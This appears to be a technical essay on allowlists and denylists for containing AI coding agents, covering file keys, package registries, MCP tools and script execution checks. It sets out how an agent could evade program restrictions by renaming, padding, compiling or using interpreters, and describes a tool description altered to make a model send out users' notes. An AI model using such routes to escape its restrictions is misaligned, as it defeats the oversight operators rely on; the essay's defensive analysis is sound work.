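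A correctly signed program can still fail to match a signer rule. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* warns that signer rules work only with RSA, an older signature method, and not with the newer elliptic-curve methods. The administrator has to approve a program with an elliptic-curve signature in some other way, such as by hash. If a thief steals Brightwell's signing key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but App Control treats programs with revoked certificates as unsigned only if the administrator turns on that option.

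### Narrowing a rule to one product and version

Sedgewick and colleagues give two cautions about trusting a publisher. First, a company may sign many programs, and the organisation may want only some of them. If Brightwell also makes a remote-control tool, a rule that permits `fetch` based on its publisher permits that tool too.

The second problem is that the rule admits old versions with known security flaws. A hash allowlist can admit them too, but only if somebody once approved them. A publisher rule admits every version the company has ever signed, including those that were never on the machine. Microsoft Tech Community gives the example of BGInfo, a Microsoft tool that shows system details on the desktop. The latest version fixes the tool's security problems, but administrators should block the older ones, which have genuine Microsoft signatures.

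App Control has narrower kinds of publisher rule that deal with both cautions. The table assumes that `fetch` 2.5 is the first safe release.

| Rule level | What the file must have | What the rule allows besides `fetch` 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Brightwell's signature | Every Brightwell program, in every version |
| SignedVersion | The signature and version 2.5 or later | Any Brightwell program numbered 2.5 or higher |
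| FilePublisher | The signature, the original name `fetch.exe`, and version 2.5 or later | Later releases of `fetch` |

SignedVersion is an odd compromise because it applies one minimum version number to unrelated products. It would block version 1.0 of a new Brightwell program and allow an outdated version 7.0 of another.

A FilePublisher rule uses the name that the developer recorded in a header inside the file, so renaming the file on disk has no effect. The administrator can instead use the product name from the same header to cover all of an application's files with one rule. Brightwell's signature covers the header, so nobody else can change the name or version without invalidating the signature. App Control also offers a rule that uses the header name without a signature, but this is much weaker because anyone who builds a program can write `fetch.exe` into its header.

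Version limits are easy to get wrong. In an allow rule, a minimum version of 2.5 permits 2.5 and everything later, but in a deny rule, according to Microsoft, the same setting on its own blocks 2.5 and everything earlier. An administrator who enters the first safe version in a deny rule therefore blocks that version too, and adding an allow rule won't unblock it because App Control applies deny rules first.

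Sedgewick and colleagues consider signatures and hashes together the most accurate basis for an allowlist, but hard to maintain. They suggest using the signature to confirm that a patch is legitimate, then adding the patch's hash to the list. The signature is checked only once, when the patch arrives, and only versions whose hashes are on the list can run.

### Trusting whatever the installer adds

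Where files have no signatures of their own, a rule can depend on how they got onto the machine. The Linux service fapolicyd, for example, trusts the files in the system's database of RPM packages (the format that Red Hat's distributions use). Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* explains that a plugin notifies fapolicyd of every change to that database. Oracle's *About the Trust Database* describes the same automatic update when someone installs a new package. Oracle contrasts fapolicyd with SELinux, which it says doesn't take into account how software reached the system.

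The arrangement depends on who can run the package manager. Installing an RPM package normally requires administrator rights, so an agent under an ordinary account can't add to the trusted files. But people often let coding agents install packages because their work requires it. Every program the agent installs this way is then trusted immediately, without anyone's approval. Even if the package manager accepts only the distributor's packages, those may well include several other download programs. If the agent can also add package sources, the allowlist no longer limits it much.

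An administrator can reduce this problem without forbidding installation. According to Red Hat, administrators have been able to use a filter file since 2023 to keep chosen files out of the trust database, even if a package installed them. The filter could exclude `fetch`, but somebody has to think of each unwanted program in advance.

A rule that trusts programs based on how they were installed will also block some programs that a coding agent installs. Red Hat's *How to create its own fapolicyd rules wisely* explains that software that doesn't come as an RPM package isn't trusted unless it brings its own rules. Python's installer, pip, and JavaScript's installer, npm, don't use RPM packages, so a compiled program that the agent installs with either won't run under the default rules until an administrator approves it.

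Windows has a similar method called a managed installer. Microsoft gives the example of Intune, a service companies use to manage their computers. An administrator can designate Intune's software on each machine as a managed installer, and that software then tags the applications it deploys. Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide* describes the tag as an extended attribute on the file, so it resembles a security label that records where the file came from.

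If the agent can request only applications that the administrator has published in Intune, the managed installer gives it a fixed list of programs to choose from. If the managed installer is instead a general download tool that the agent controls, everything the tool writes gets the tag. App Control checks the tag only after the deny and allow rules, so a deny rule for `fetch` still works when a managed installer has tagged the file.

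After checking the tags, App Control can query Microsoft's Intelligent Security Graph, a cloud service that uses AI models to assess a file's reputation. Microsoft warns that this can approve too much, because an installer's good reputation passes to the files it writes. If the installer starts the new application when it finishes, files that the application writes during that first run can also be approved. If a development tool generates programs during that run, all of those programs could be approved.

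### Trusting a whole disk

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), the Linux module for fixed-function devices, can trust every program on a verified disk volume. It relies on dm-verity, which builds a tree of hashes over the volume much as fs-verity does over a single file. The builder of the device signs the root of the tree. The main part of a policy can then be two lines:

```
DEFAULT op=EXECUTE action=DENY
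op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

The first line refuses to execute anything by default, and the second allows files from a volume with a valid signature.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE's developers preferred this to signing files separately with IMA because one signature covers the whole volume and the kernel checks each block as it reads it, as with fs-verity. Checking every read also protects against a disk that supplies the approved contents for the check and different contents afterwards. Because the hash tree includes the files' extended attributes, someone who edits the disk on another machine can't remove security labels unnoticed.

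On such a device, an agent has no trusted installer to use. It can download `fetch` to a writable disk, but the kernel won't run the file from there. To add a program, someone has to build and sign a new volume. But if an automated service signs every volume it builds, and the agent can add files to the build, IPE will run those files too. According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE doesn't protect against malicious developers who have authorised access to a signing certificate. It wouldn't protect against an agent with that access either.

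IPE's policies also need signatures, so even an administrator account on the device can't load a policy that allows everything. Each policy has a version number to stop anyone from reloading an older, weaker one. But the kernel doesn't keep the number when the device restarts, so the device has to load its current policy soon after each start.

### Why a package name is a weak key

Coding agents get much of their software by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An agent that runs `pip install` with a package's name gets whatever is registered under that name. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register a package and that neither registry reviews first uploads. So a rule that approves a package by name approves code from whoever registered that name first.

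Attackers took advantage of this long before agents. Some register common misspellings of popular package names. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that installers could fetch a public package in place of a company's internal package with the same name. Language models have made another version of the attack possible, because they sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

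In April 2026, Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In November, Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package mentions were invented. The questions came from Spracklen and colleagues, who in 2024 had found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best 2026 model did no better than the best 2024 model, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, now had a rate close to the others.

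The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. But few people seem to register invented names. Of the 2,282 different names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered about six months later, and Churilov found a malware record for only one of them. The list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

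As a rough estimate, if a model invents 4% of the package names it mentions and someone later registers 1% of those, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a package registered under an invented name. This assumes that people are equally likely to register names the model invents often and names it invents rarely. The danger arises when someone has registered the name, because the installation then succeeds. If nobody has, the installer reports an error and the agent can look for the right package.

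Churilov also found that the models suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had once contained malware and that the registries had since removed.

Agents that can look up a package before installing it may do better than the models in the test, which only answered questions. But some wrong names exist in the registry, so looking them up won't reveal the mistake. *Names Can Hurt (2026)* tested small models that run on a user's own computer. Its classifier raised 179 flags, often several for the same package name, and half were for names that existed on PyPI but had suspicious details. One was `skimage`, the name Python programs use to import a library whose package is called `scikit-image`. An agent that sees an error about a missing `skimage` could easily install the wrong package.

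A correct name is not enough either, because the agent may get the package from the wrong place. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents following a project's setup instructions were far better at noticing bad names than bad sources, and installed packages from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them, so they had the knowledge but didn't apply it during setup. A short security prompt, combined with a fixed check of name, source and version before installation, closed most of this gap.

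### Pins, lockfiles and provenance

Developers have three common ways to make a package's identity more exact. The simplest is to pin a version, for example by requesting only 2.5.0. This prevents an unexpected upgrade to a malicious release. But a version number is only another name, and a different registry can supply different files under the same name and number.

A lockfile also records a hash for each package, including the packages that other packages need. npm writes these hashes into its lockfile by default, while pip has a mode that refuses any package without a matching hash. The installer can then detect changes to a package's contents, whichever registry it comes from. But if the agent picks a malicious package and writes its hash into the lockfile, every later installation from that lockfile will install the same malicious package. A sensible rule is to let the agent install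 freely from an existing lockfile but have a person review changes to it.

Signed provenance is closer to a publisher rule. The service that builds a package signs a statement linking the package's hash to its source repository and build process. A rule can then accept any release from the expected repository. The rule still accepts malicious code if someone gets it into that repository. Provenance for an unfamiliar package proves little, because an attacker can build a malicious package from a public repository and get a valid statement for it.

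| Method | Detects different contents under the same version? | Accepts a new release without a new entry? | Protects against a wrong name at the first installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | No | No | No |
| Lockfile hash | Yes | No | No |
| Signed provenance | Yes | Yes, from the same repository | Only if the rule already specifies the right repository |

npm has supported signed provenance since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, but both leave it to the publisher whether to provide it. A rule that required it everywhere would therefore reject many legitimate packages. The registries also protect some names directly. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, and npm often puts an empty placeholder where it has removed malware, so that nobody else can take the name. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and outsiders can't register names under it. These measures leave gaps. When Churilov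 sent PyPI's security team a list of more than 100 names that all five models had invented, the team replied that outsiders could still register 41 of them.

### Tools and skills that change after approval

Agents also fetch tools by name. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, through which a program called a tool server offers tools to an agent. The server sends each tool's name, description and list of parameters, and the harness passes them to the model. The description affects what the model does, much as an instruction would.

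A server can change a tool's description at any time, and the protocol has a message for announcing changes to the list of tools. Suppose a user approves a tool called `read_page`, whose description is "Returns the text of a web page". A month later, the server adds an instruction for the model to send the user's recent notes with each request. If the harness stores the approval only under the names of the server and the tool, the approval still applies after the description changes.

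A stored hash reveals the change. When the user approves the tool, the harness puts its name, description and parameters in a fixed order, hashes them and saves the result. It hashes them again whenever the server resends its tool list, and asks the user about any difference. The fixed order prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order. Harmless corrections also change the hash, so users may get used to approving changes without reading them.

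If the publisher signs the description instead, the harness can accept changes from the same publisher and reject those from anyone else. The user then sees fewer prompts but has no protection if the publisher turns malicious or loses control of the signing key. Neither method detects changes to the code behind a tool on a remote server, which can change while the description stays the same.

Skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts an agent uses for a particular job, are easier to check because their files are on the agent's machine. A hash has to cover every file, since a changed script matters as much as a changed instruction. But if the instructions include downloading the latest version of a program, the skill's hash doesn't cover that program.

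Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, list third-party skills and plugins that nobody can verify among the gaps in today's agent systems. They add that the usual remedies, frozen versions and strict allowlists, keep agents from safely using open collections of skills, which do much to make agents useful. Their proposed system would give agents verifiable identities through a central registry.

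Existing products have taken smaller steps. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the account or internet domain in a server's name. This makes the name a better guide to who published the server, but not to what the server does. Claude Code asks the user before it connects to a tool server that a project's files have added, and its settings can list approved servers by name. Such a list doesn't identify a particular version of a server or its tool descriptions.

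## Does it matter whether the list permits or forbids?

Any of these keys can go on an allowlist or a denylist. That choice affects security at least as much as the choice of key, because it determines what an agent must do to run an unwanted program.

### Leaving a key and acquiring one

Suppose an administrator wants to keep an agent from running `fetch`, a made-up download program. If the administrator puts the program's key on a denylist, the agent needs a file that behaves like `fetch` but has any other key. If the administrator instead uses an allowlist and leaves the key out, the file must have one of the approved keys.

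Let F be the set of files that behave like `fetch` and that the agent can make or obtain. A denylist L keeps `fetch` out only if it contains k(f) for every f in F, while an allowlist L keeps it out only if it contains k(f) for no f in F. If the agent can produce a thousand variants, the denylist must contain the key of every one. The allowlist blocks them all without listing any, as long as none has the same key as an approved program. The dangerous error is therefore a missed match on a denylist and a false match on an allowlist.

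It is generally easier to change a file's identifier than to acquire a particular one. Adding one byte to a file changes its hash and breaks its publisher's signature. Copying it to the agent's own directory gives the copy a new path and often a new label. However, nobody can in practice build a file to match an approved hash, and a valid signature requires the publisher's secret key. Putting a file at an approved path requires permission to write there, and policy controls who may assign an approved label.

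Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker Allow and Deny Actions on Rules* calls the deny action generally less secure than the allow action, because a user could modify a denied file so that the rule no longer matches it. It advises against allowing everything and then denying particular files.

Apple added an allowlist and a denylist to macOS 27 for managed Macs, and they differ in which keys are enough to identify a program. According to Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, an entry on either list can use a hash of the program's signed code or the developer's Team ID, which Apple issues. The signing ID, a name that the developer chooses, is enough by itself only on the denylist. This is probably because any developer could give a program the signing ID of an approved one, whereas using a forbidden ID would only get the program blocked. The signing ID is still a weak key on the denylist,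 because whoever signs a modified copy of a blocked program can choose another ID. A path can narrow an entry on either list but can't replace the other keys.

People also tend to notice a missed match sooner on an allowlist, where somebody usually complains that a program won't start, than on a denylist, where the program runs and nothing looks wrong.

### `fetch` under both kinds of list

In the table, the denylist contains the key of `fetch` and lets everything else run. The allowlist contains only the keys of other programs. `fetch` is signed by its publisher, the fictional Brightwell, which is not approved. The agent makes one change and tries to run the result.

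| List and key | Rename | Copy to a home directory | Padding in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist, path | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Denylist, hash | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Denylist, label | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |
| Denylist, publisher | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Allowlist, path | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allowlist, hash | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allowlist, label | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
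| Allowlist, publisher | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Whichever key a denylist uses, at least one kind of change gets past it, while an allowlist stops all of them. Adding more keys to the denylist doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can combine changes. For example, a program that has been copied and padded has a new path, a new hash, no valid signature and usually a new label.

The hash entries require only a sound hash function, but the path and label entries depend on permissions. An agent running under an ordinary account can usually copy `fetch` to a directory where programs may run, but it usually can't rename or pad the original.

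For a path allowlist, the rename and copy entries hold only if the agent can't write to an approved directory, replace an approved file or mount something over an approved path. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for AppLocker* says administrators still need to restrict access to files in a directory covered by a path rule, whether the rule allows or denies them.

SELinux has no denylist in the strict sense, because it refuses whatever no rule allows. An administrator gets the same effect by letting the agent's domain execute every ordinary type but not `fetch_exec_t`. The three label entries for the denylist then depend on the following:

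- After a rename, the rule still matches if the file stays on the same filesystem and nobody resets its label.
- The copy runs if the domain may execute the type that new files get in the home directory.
- Padding leaves the label alone only if the agent edits the existing file. Many editors instead save a new file and move it over the old one, and the new file may get another label.

A label allowlist lets the agent's domain execute only a few approved types. Renaming `fetch` or padding it in place doesn't give it an approved type unless somebody relabels it. A copy of `fetch` stays blocked if new files in the agent's directories don't get an approved type and the agent can't relabel files or overwrite a file that already has an approved type. The first condition often fails in practice because many policies let users run programs from their home directories.

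The denylist's result in the publisher row can be improved. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes Santa, an open-source tool that controls which programs run on Macs. Santa can be set to block any program with a bad signature, which should stop a padded copy whose signature no longer matches its contents. A version with no signature would still get past a rule against the publisher.

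An administrator can also use both lists together, which makes a deny rule much stronger when the agent can't change the forbidden key without losing the approved one. Suppose Brightwell is an approved publisher, but the administrator denies `fetch` by its hash. A renamed or copied `fetch` still has the forbidden hash. Padding the file changes the hash but also invalidates the signature it needs for approval. To get past both rules, the agent needs a file with a valid Brightwell signature and a different hash, such as an older release of `fetch`.

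### Several names for one file

AppArmor's critics objected that a file can have several paths. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006), a blog post against path-based control, calls paths "ambiguous identifiers for files". Crispin Cowan, one of AppArmor's developers, replied in the comments of the Linux news site LWN, posting as crispin (2006) in *Kernel Summit 2006*. He agreed that this would be a problem for a blacklist, which has to name every file a program may not use. But AppArmor names the files a program may use. If a profile grants access to `/etc/shadow`, a second name for that file gives the program nothing new.

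The argument came up again two years later in a discussion of TOMOYO, another path-based system. The kernel developer Matthew Wilcox objected that nobody should be able to edit a protected file just by making a hard link to it. Cowan (2008) agreed that a path-based deny rule is "trivially bypassable" and said AppArmor therefore had no deny rules.

AppArmor's manual still describes a profile's rules as a whitelist, but the syntax now includes deny rules and a mode called `default_allow`, in which a profile permits whatever no rule covers. A deny rule for `/usr/local/bin/fetch` in a profile that otherwise permits everything has the weakness Cowan conceded.

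Cowan's defence of permitted names has a gap when a permitted directory is writable. Cowan considered a program that may read everything in `/tmp`, where anyone can usually create files. If somebody creates `/tmp/mumblebarf` as another name for `/etc/shadow`, the program can read the password hashes. Cowan answered that this person must already have had the privileges to create such a powerful alias.

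That reply was incomplete for Linux in 2006, because an ordinary user could often make a hard link to another user's file on the same filesystem, even without permission to read it. Linux later added a setting that restricts this, and AppArmor checks links made by a process that has a profile. The reply works if those checks cover every process that can write to the directory, but not if an unconfined agent can create an alias for a confined program to open.

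If a directory is both writable and approved for running programs, the agent usually doesn't need an alias, because it can copy `fetch` into the directory. A link helps mainly when the agent may execute a file but not read it, since copying requires reading. In either case, the allowlist fails because the agent can give an unapproved program an approved path.

On the kernel mailing list, Linda Walsh (2006) suggested putting all permitted programs on one volume that users can't write to, such as a read-only disk. Hard links can't cross volumes, so nobody can link a program from another volume into this one. Nobody can copy a program there either, which matters more for `fetch`.

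Allowlists have more trouble with the reverse situation, in which one path leads to several files. A critic in the *Kernel Summit 2006* thread cited AppArmor's policy for BIND, a server that looks up internet addresses. The policy granted access to every path because BIND was supposed to restrict itself to a small directory first. If that step failed, the same rule covered the whole filesystem. Other commenters replied that the policy should grant access only to BIND's own directory, by its full path. If the restriction then failed, BIND still couldn't reach anything outside that directory, and it would stop working because it would look for its files in the wrong place. That fixes the example, but it also shows that a path allowlist is safe only if the administrator knows where each path leads.

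### What no key can recognise

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no procedure can reliably identify all programs by what they do. A list therefore can't rely on behaviour as a better key for recognising `fetch` in any form.

Suppose a procedure D could always determine whether two programs behave identically. Cohen builds two programs, P1 and P2, that each run D on the pair. If D returns "identical", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they behave differently. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

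A denylist has an easier task than D because it compares files with one known program, but the same limit applies. For any program M, one can build a program Q that runs M in isolation, discards the output and then does exactly what `fetch` does. If M eventually stops, Q produces the same results as `fetch`, only later; otherwise, Q never downloads anything. A procedure that could recognise every equivalent of `fetch` could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

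Computing a key and looking it up in a finite list is also a procedure, so no computable key can recognise every equivalent of `fetch` and nothing else. A rule that blocks every program does catch every equivalent of `fetch`, but it blocks all harmless programs too. An allowlist avoids the problem in a similar way, by blocking nearly every program, including many harmless ones.

Denylists can still be useful despite the theorem, because a key can cover particular changes completely. A hash recognises every exact copy of `fetch`, whatever its name or location. A hash of only the parts of a file that the system loads would also recognise copies with padding elsewhere. Cohen says any particular virus can be detected by a particular scheme, but any given scheme can be circumvented by a particular virus. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't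 mean hopeless". A denylist may be adequate against accidental use of `fetch`, or against an agent that only renames and copies files.

Denylists are in one respect weaker than the theorem implies, because it concerns programs that behave identically. An agent that wants to download a file can use any program that downloads it, including one it writes itself.

### What an allowlist costs a coding agent

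A strict allowlist blocks programs a coding agent has just compiled, even though running them may be the purpose of the task.

Allowlists are hard to maintain even without agents. Sedgewick and colleagues consider them more practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and warn that organisations will need dedicated staff to manage them. Google created Santa in 2014 for its own Macs. According to slides from a 2024 talk by North Pole Security, which now maintains Santa, most of Google's machines block unknown programs, but maintaining the allowlists was "not feasible at scale", so Google's employees vote on which programs to allow.

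Automating approval also creates problems. The design company Figma used Santa with rules that automatically approve software from package managers. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026) reports that these grew to 80,000 hash rules. A new laptop needed several minutes to download them, and if the connection dropped, Santa could block Chrome and Slack. Figma solved this by storing rules for its critical applications on each machine.

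The next table compares three ways to deal with programs that nobody has approved, assuming that `fetch` itself isn't approved either.

| Response | Copied or padded `fetch` | Newly compiled program | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid execution from writable locations | Blocked | Blocked | Testing compiled code on the machine |
| Approve build outputs automatically | Blocked | Runs without new limits | Using ready-made tools that nobody has approved |
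| Run new files in a confined domain | Runs within the domain's limits | Runs within the domain's limits | Tasks that need access beyond those limits |

Blocking the agent from running program files in any directory it can write to gives the strongest protection, because it stops files the agent has copied, padded, downloaded or compiled. This rule suits an agent that edits documents or operates installed software. A coding agent, however, could write and compile a program but couldn't test it or run tools it installs in the project folder. A team can move the tests to a separate build server and let the agent read the results, but each test is then slower, and the server needs its own limits because it runs the unapproved code.

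Santa accommodates developers by automatically approving programs built with a compiler that an administrator has marked as trusted. When the compiler finishes writing a file, Santa checks whether it is a Mac program and, if so, creates a rule that allows it for six months on that machine only. A program that the developer downloads or copies from elsewhere gets no such rule. sysdesign-wiki lists the command `go run` as a known limitation of this method, presumably because it compiles a program and starts it at once, before Santa has approved the file.

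The choice of trusted tool matters. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* warns that trusting Apple's `codesign` in this way could let any program be re-signed and run. `codesign` only adds a signature to a finished program, so its use doesn't show that anyone built the program on that machine.

Even with a well-chosen compiler, automatic approval protects less against an agent than against ordinary malware. It depends on the developer being trustworthy and the danger coming from outside, but a coding agent is itself the developer, and the rule is supposed to restrict it. The agent can compile its own version of `fetch` and so give an unapproved program an approved key, which an allowlist has to prevent.

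In Standalone mode, Santa instead holds each unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or a password, then creates a rule for the program's signing ID or hash. If the rule uses the hash, each new build needs another approval. North Pole Security's *Forged at Google. Sharpened here* also describes a temporary exit for developers who run into an unexpected block. Santa lets unknown programs run for a few minutes, then blocks them again. An agent on the same machine could also run them during that time, so it shouldn't be able to request the exit itself.

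The third response lets new programs run but limits what they can do, for example by keeping them in the agent's SELinux domain or AppArmor profile. AppArmor's child profiles can confine a program when the agent starts it and leave it unrestricted when a person does.

Santa added a similar feature in June 2026. North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules* explains that an administrator can require a program to start inside a sandbox, with limits on files, network connections and child processes. Santa blocks the program if someone starts it directly. The program's child processes all inherit the sandbox, so sandboxing an agent also limits every program it compiles and starts. If the sandbox profile contains an error, the program doesn't run.

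But the sandbox doesn't by itself approve the new programs, so Santa in its strict Lockdown mode would still block them. An update in October 2026 added annotations, which Santa can attach to a process and everything it starts. North Pole Security's example attaches one to Claude Code. A fallback rule can then check for the annotation and let an unknown program run because Claude Code started it, without needing a key for the new file.

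Confinement protects whatever lies outside its limits. If the domain has no network access, a copy of `fetch` can run but can't download anything, and neither can a download program the agent has just written. But if the domain allows network access so the agent can install packages, both programs can reach the same servers as the package installer. Tests that contact an outside database or read a file elsewhere on the machine will fail until the administrator loosens the limits.

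For a coding agent, confinement is usually the best of the three because it alone lets the agent test its programs while still restricting them. The administrator still needs an allowlist, but it lists files and network destinations, which change much less often than the programs the agent builds. The rest of the machine can keep a strict program allowlist, so that unknown programs run only inside the agent's confined domain.

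## What happens when a permitted program runs other code?

An identity rule allows or blocks one program file, usually when the program starts, but much of the code that runs afterwards may come from other files or from no file at all. Suppose an administrator forbids `fetch`, the invented download program, and approves Python, which runs scripts. An agent can write a short Python script that downloads the same data. When the agent runs the script, the kernel checks Python, finds it on the allowlist and starts it. Python's path, hash, label and signature are the same whatever the script does.

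### Where the other code comes from

Python is an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as text and carries them out. When Python opens a script, the kernel handles this as a process reading a text file, just as it does when someone opens the script in an editor. *Closing the script execution control gap*, a 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference talk summary, explains that the kernel can control access only to resources it manages, while interpreters have no information about the system's security policy.

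Whether the kernel applies its execution checks to a script can depend on how someone starts it. If the script's first line specifies its interpreter, a user can start the script like any other program, and the kernel then checks both the script and the interpreter. If the user instead starts Python and gives it the script's name, the kernel applies those checks only to Python, even though the same interpreter runs the same text.

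Compiled programs also load shared libraries, which are files of code that several programs use. The hash of `fetch` doesn't cover its libraries, so a library update can change how `fetch` behaves without changing its hash. The kernel can check libraries more easily than scripts, because a process normally has to ask the kernel to load a library into memory as executable code. IPE, the module for fixed-function devices, checks libraries at that point. A sample log entry in the Linux kernel documentation shows IPE blocking a copy of the standard C library.

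Some code never exists as a file. Many interpreters speed up a script by translating parts of it into machine code as it runs. IPE can't verify this code, because nobody could have approved it in advance.

An approved program may not need extra code to do a forbidden program's job. Many ordinary applications can download files or start other programs as part of their normal work. If an agent uses one of them instead of `fetch`, the rule still matches the approved program correctly, so there is no missed match or false match. But the program can do more than the administrator had in mind.

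### What official guidance recommends

In their guide for NIST, Sedgewick and colleagues write that most allowlisting tools can monitor at least some files besides programs, such as libraries, scripts, macros and browser add-ons. Some tools can permit or block individual scripts, while others can only permit or block a whole class, such as all JavaScript. Blocking a class generally means blocking its interpreter, which is a poor choice for a coding agent. The agent needs Python to test a Python project, but permitting Python lets it run any Python script.

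The guide also says that most of these tools check files in storage and don't ensure the code stays unaltered in memory. Two products that advertise allowlisting may therefore offer quite different protection once an approved program is running.

Microsoft publishes a list of legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around App Control, its allowlisting system for Windows, and recommends blocking them. Australia's official guidance also recommends applying this list, since most allowlists approve such programs by default. *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (paulberg, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, makes an exception for programs that are absolutely necessary for the business. Some of the listed programs are scripting and build tools, so a coding agent may well need them. Microsoft can also add a program only after somebody discovers that it is risky, which is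 the usual weakness of a denylist.

### Script and library rules on Windows

AppLocker has separate sets of rules for programs, libraries, scripts, installers and packaged apps. The library rules add protection, but they slow programs down somewhat, and an administrator who turns them on has to allow every library that the approved programs use.

Script rules depend on the interpreter to enforce them. Before running a script, PowerShell, Microsoft's main scripting tool, checks with Windows whether the policy allows it, and then enforces the decision itself. The rules don't cover interpreters from other companies that skip this check, so the administrator has to decide whether to allow those interpreters at all.

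When App Control enforces a policy, PowerShell gives approved scripts the full language and runs other code in Constrained Language mode. This mode keeps the basic language and most ordinary commands but removes most ways of calling directly into Windows or creating new compiled code. The restrictions also apply to commands that a person or an agent types. A user can still do routine administration with unapproved code, but that code can also do harm with the commands that remain.

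Approving scripts in advance affects how developers write them. Microsoft's *Extension support for the management of Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) enforced infrastructure* requires developers of extensions for one of the company's management tools to sign all their PowerShell code. It tells them to write a fixed function and pass the user's input to it as a parameter, rather than insert the input into the script's text. The text then stays the same each time, so a signature made in advance remains valid. An agent can benefit from this if it supplies parameters to a few signed scripts, but not if it writes a new script for each task.

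The administrator has to check that these protections are on. App Control has an option that turns off script enforcement. The sample policy in paulberg's post includes that option, so anyone who copied the policy unchanged would have no script enforcement. Another option, Dynamic Code Security, protects against changes to code at run time.

### How a Linux interpreter can ask the kernel

Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, which gives interpreters a general way to check whether the kernel would allow a file to run. Mickaël Salaün sent the first version of the proposal to the kernel developers on 12 December 2018 and the twenty-third exactly six years later. Earlier designs included a special way of opening files and a new system call.

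Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how it works. For a Python script, the steps would be as follows:

1. Python opens the script and receives a file descriptor, which is a reference to that particular open file.
2. It sends the kernel an `execveat` request, a relative of execve, with the descriptor and the new flag.
3. The kernel makes the checks it would make before running the file, but doesn't run it. These cover the permission bits, any ban on running files from that disk, and the rules of security modules.
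4. Python runs the script if the kernel would allow it. If not, Python's response depends on two settings described below.

Python has the kernel check the open file instead of a path, so putting a different file at that path between the check and the read doesn't change what Python reads. The check works for plain text because the kernel ignores the file's format. It doesn't cover the script's dependencies, so Python has to request a separate check for each library the script imports.

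The check lets existing identity rules cover scripts, but some security modules needed changes first. Huang (2025), in *ipe: add script enforcement mechanism with AT_EXECVE_CHECK*, explains that IPE could previously check the interpreter but not the scripts it executed. IMA, which checks files by their hashes, also uses the new flag for scripts.

Two settings, called securebits, determine what an interpreter should do with the answer. One restricts script files, and the other denies code that doesn't come from a file, such as typed commands. A process can set them without administrator rights and lock them so that nobody can turn them off later. The processes it starts inherit the settings.

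| Restrict files | Deny typed code | What the interpreter should do | Where this makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check so that administrators can review the results | Preparing for stricter settings |
| On | Off | Run only files that pass, and accept typed code | Sessions of trusted users |
| Off | On | Run any script file, and refuse typed code | Services whose scripts another system already verifies |
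| On | On | Run only files that pass, and refuse typed code | System services that run only trusted scripts |

The check is only as strict as the rules it applies. If the kernel checks only permission bits, an agent can usually mark its own script as executable, and the script will pass. The documentation therefore says that only trusted code should be executable, which requires some protection against changes to that code. One common policy is that no process may both write to a file and execute it.

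A script can also change after it has passed the check. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE*, proposed letting interpreters block changes to a script while they run it, as the kernel does for a program it executes directly. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, rejected the idea, arguing that this was the interpreters' job and that making arbitrary files unwritable would break other software. Salaün agreed that the proposal wasn't a good approach but still wanted a solution. In the same discussion, Aleksa Sarai of SUSE expected anyone who really needed the protection to use fs-verity or dm-verity, which make the files read-only. That would work well for installed scripts, but not for scripts an agent is still editing.

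### Why typed code needs its own setting

When someone types code directly into an interpreter, there is no script file whose path, label or signature a rule could check. A system could hash the text, but the hash would rarely match an approved one, because people and agents keep typing new code.

Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control*, says there is no reliable way to identify the origin of code that arrives from another program, so a secure system should be able to refuse it. The exception is input that comes straight from an ordinary file, because the interpreter can check that file with the kernel.

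The documentation also says that when typed code is denied, an interpreter should refuse any code it receives as an argument. An agent's harness commonly passes each command to the shell this way, so a shell that followed the rule would refuse all of these commands, including harmless ones. An administrator who wants the agent to keep its shell therefore has to allow typed code in the shell. The agent can then pass code to Python without saving a script first, unless something else limits Python.

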